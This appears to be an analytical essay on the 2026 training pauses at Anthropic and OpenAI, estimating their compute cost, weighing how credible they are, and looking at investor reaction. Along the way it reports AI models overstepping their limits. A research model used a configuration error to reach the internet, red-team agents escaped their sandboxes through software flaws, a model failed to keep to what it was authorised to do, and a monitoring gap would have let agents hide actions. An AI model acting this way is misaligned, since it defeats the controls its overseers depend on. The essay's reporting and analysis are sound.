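Anthropic also cut back some RL that summer. It wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. (An environment is a set of tasks, with the software and tools a model needs to attempt them.)

The choice of environments suggests that safety was the real motive. A lab that only wanted to save chips would have cut its least useful training, regardless of how risky it was. Other RL could continue. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% in the third quarter, and the company released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Nobody outside the company knows whether the machines freed by the pause were used to serve customers or to run safer training.

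### Eleven days in September

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company later said it had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. It restarted on 1 October.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed RL and internal inference. OpenAI didn't mention pretraining there, so pretraining may never have stopped, although press reports generally described this as a pause in training. OpenAI was worried about models that browse the web or run code, which a model doesn't do during pretraining.

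OpenAI used some of its compute to test its own defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that sometime after the July incident the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

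It's unclear whether OpenAI used any of the other machines to serve customers. It had a reason to, since it was turning away Pro subscribers nine days before the pause began. But 11 days is a short time to switch a machine to serving customers and back.

OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra freed no training chips, but OpenAI avoided launching another popular model while it was short of machines to run GPT-6 Astra.

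On 30 November OpenAI said its September pause had hurt its competitive position, Business Standard reports. The company published no figure with that statement, so we can only roughly estimate what the compute cost. At Amodei's figure of $10–15 billion a year for a gigawatt, the imaginary lab's 40,000 chips would cost about $50–70 million for 11 days. OpenAI is several times larger, but even a few hundred million dollars is small next to its planned spending.

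Lost time against rivals probably mattered more. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's pause began. OpenAI cited the lost time while arguing for common industry standards, so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster competitors. That argument gives OpenAI a reason to emphasise the lost time, but its complaint fits what its rivals were doing.

### Anthropic discloses its delay twice

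Anthropic first disclosed the delay of its next pretraining run to investors, in its prospectus of 26 October. It said it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. Tech Trenches found the passage among the prospectus's risk factors, where Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

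Amodei presented what appears to be the same decision as a safety measure on 30 November, 11 days after the shares began trading. He now said the delay would last "at least six weeks" and gave better alignment, as well as security, as a main reason. He wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. Tech Trenches interprets this as the same fact presented to two audiences, first as a danger to profits and then as leadership on safety.

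Both descriptions can be true. Securities law requires a company to warn investors about costs, and a chief executive who wants new laws will naturally stress the benefits. The order of the disclosures helps Anthropic's case. If the run starts on 1 January after exactly six weeks' delay, Anthropic had meant to begin on 20 November. Whatever the exact day, the original date was in November and investors learned of the delay before it passed, so Anthropic didn't make up the story that month to explain a run that had already slipped.

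Much of the essay describes how Anthropic was using the time. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. According to Mathur, it was also improving its RL environments and pretraining data, and checking major new algorithms before using them in training to see whether they would make models harder to monitor. The staff who had already moved to safety came mainly from the pretraining, RL and inference teams.

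Anthropic's 14-day rule delays the use of new models to improve later ones, but it doesn't apply to alignment, security or other safety work. No chips have to stand idle, because a new model can do safety work while older models continue with the other work. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the rule throughout, AI would be able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later than otherwise.

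### Did Anthropic really pause?

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to continue. Outsiders can't see how the 14-day rule is applied either, since Anthropic judges which research counts as safety work. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei doesn't say who checks the two weeks or whether anyone will publish a log.

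The dates could also fit an ordinary gap between training runs, as one commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected. Another noted that a six-week pause would end close to the day the new Congress sits, which would suit a company asking for legislation.

RogerDearnaley, another commenter, replies that Anthropic did more than move a date, because it took a significant number of researchers off capabilities work. Those transfers are some evidence that the pause is real, but they would also make sense during a natural gap, when pretraining engineers have less to do. Such a gap is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic also moved more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders.

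Holding back finished models is stronger evidence, because Anthropic had already paid to train them and could have sold access. But it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the hold did not stop all releases. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes new frontier releases as on hold without mentioning these two, which makes the hold sound broader than it was.

A false claim would also be risky. Tech Trenches, though sceptical, believes that Anthropic did change something, because a false prospectus would carry legal risk. Another commenter, Afterimage, argues that faking the pause would sacrifice the company's reputation for very little gain. These are good reasons to believe that Anthropic delayed a planned run, but they are weaker evidence of how much sooner it would have been ready to start.

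An outside evaluator with access to internal plans could settle that. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and left before the delay began. It was studying how fast the company was progressing, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. A lab that is improving faster gives up more progress if it stops everything for a week, but Anthropic didn't stop everything, and the research that METR had found to be accelerating could mostly continue.

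OpenAI's pauses are no easier to check. The company restarted training on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this by October.

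### How much work stopped

The imaginary lab gives a sense of scale. Its chips provide 13 million chip-weeks in a year.

| Pause, applied to the imaginary lab | Chips affected | Chip-weeks | Share of the year's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two weeks without RL | Up to 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.3% |
| OpenAI's 11 days in September | Up to 40,000 | 63,000 | 0.5% |
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 50,000 | 300,000 | 2.3% |

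Several of the chip numbers are invented, and the table leaves out OpenAI's hold on its largest run and Anthropic's summer pause because their size isn't public. The table still shows how little of a lab's total work these pauses affected. Anthropic also only delayed its pretraining, and can still do it in January if it is willing to displace the work the machines would otherwise do that month.

Anthropic's delay affects about three times as much compute as OpenAI's two training pauses combined, but it isn't necessarily three times as disruptive, because most of Anthropic's research continued. OpenAI's September pause was shorter, but it may have disrupted more work per chip because researchers lost access to the newest models, which they used every day.

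### Investors and chip buyers

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, according to WPXI. They rose about 7% that morning, and Tech Trenches concludes that the market didn't treat six weeks as a cost. But more than half of the day's rise came after the morning, which fits index funds buying the stock before MSCI added it at the close.

The rise is also far too large to reflect the delay alone. For a company worth about a trillion dollars, 15.9% is roughly $150 billion, while a six-week delay probably postpones $2 billion or less in revenue. Some investors may have liked the prospect of regulation that Anthropic could afford more easily than smaller rivals, so we can't tell from the price how they valued the pause itself.

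Nvidia's sales show no sign of the pauses either. Its revenue reached a record $107.6 billion in the autumn quarter, when OpenAI was stopping and restarting its training. This is weak evidence about future demand, because the labs had committed to buying those chips long before. A lab's decision in September to buy fewer chips would not affect Nvidia's revenue for months.

Rents react faster, and they did begin to slip in October. The labs' pauses are an unlikely cause, because OpenAI had already restarted by then and Anthropic's pretraining run wasn't due until November. Anthropic's delay could have added to the further fall in November if the company used the freed machines in place of some it rented by the week or month, but the new export rules are a simpler explanation.

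### The labs that kept going

Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that the last ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google must have done much of the training for these models before the autumn, so the releases don't show how much training it was doing in November. But it plainly didn't wait for Anthropic or OpenAI.

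Google has its own chips and a large income from other businesses, so in theory it could have paused more easily than the two labs that did. Those two rent most of their compute and complain most about not having enough, which makes it hard to argue that a shortage prevents short pauses.

This doesn't show that the shortage encouraged the pauses. OpenAI paused after security failures that it could hardly ignore, and both it and Anthropic were already under public pressure. Scarcity could have made the decisions easier by giving idle machines profitable work, but neither company cited unmet customer demand as a reason to pause or a lack of chips as a reason to restart. Labs also don't announce the pauses they consider and reject, so the shortage could have prevented others without the public knowing.

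Rivals' actions may have mattered more. RogerDearnaley points out that OpenAI had to slow down in the autumn by about as much as Anthropic later did. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days, compared with Anthropic's 42 or more, but OpenAI had also shelved a model. Anthropic therefore lost less ground to its closest competitor than it would have in the spring. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down, and they accepted some of it anyway.

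Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. The 2026 record fits that description and contains no training pause longer than a few weeks. Every lab kept selling its existing models during its pauses, and none gave up a year's lead or risked missing a payment to a supplier. Anthropic faces a somewhat harder decision in January, when it has to start the run or extend the delay, with Google's new models already on sale and more of Anthropic's machines arriving each month.
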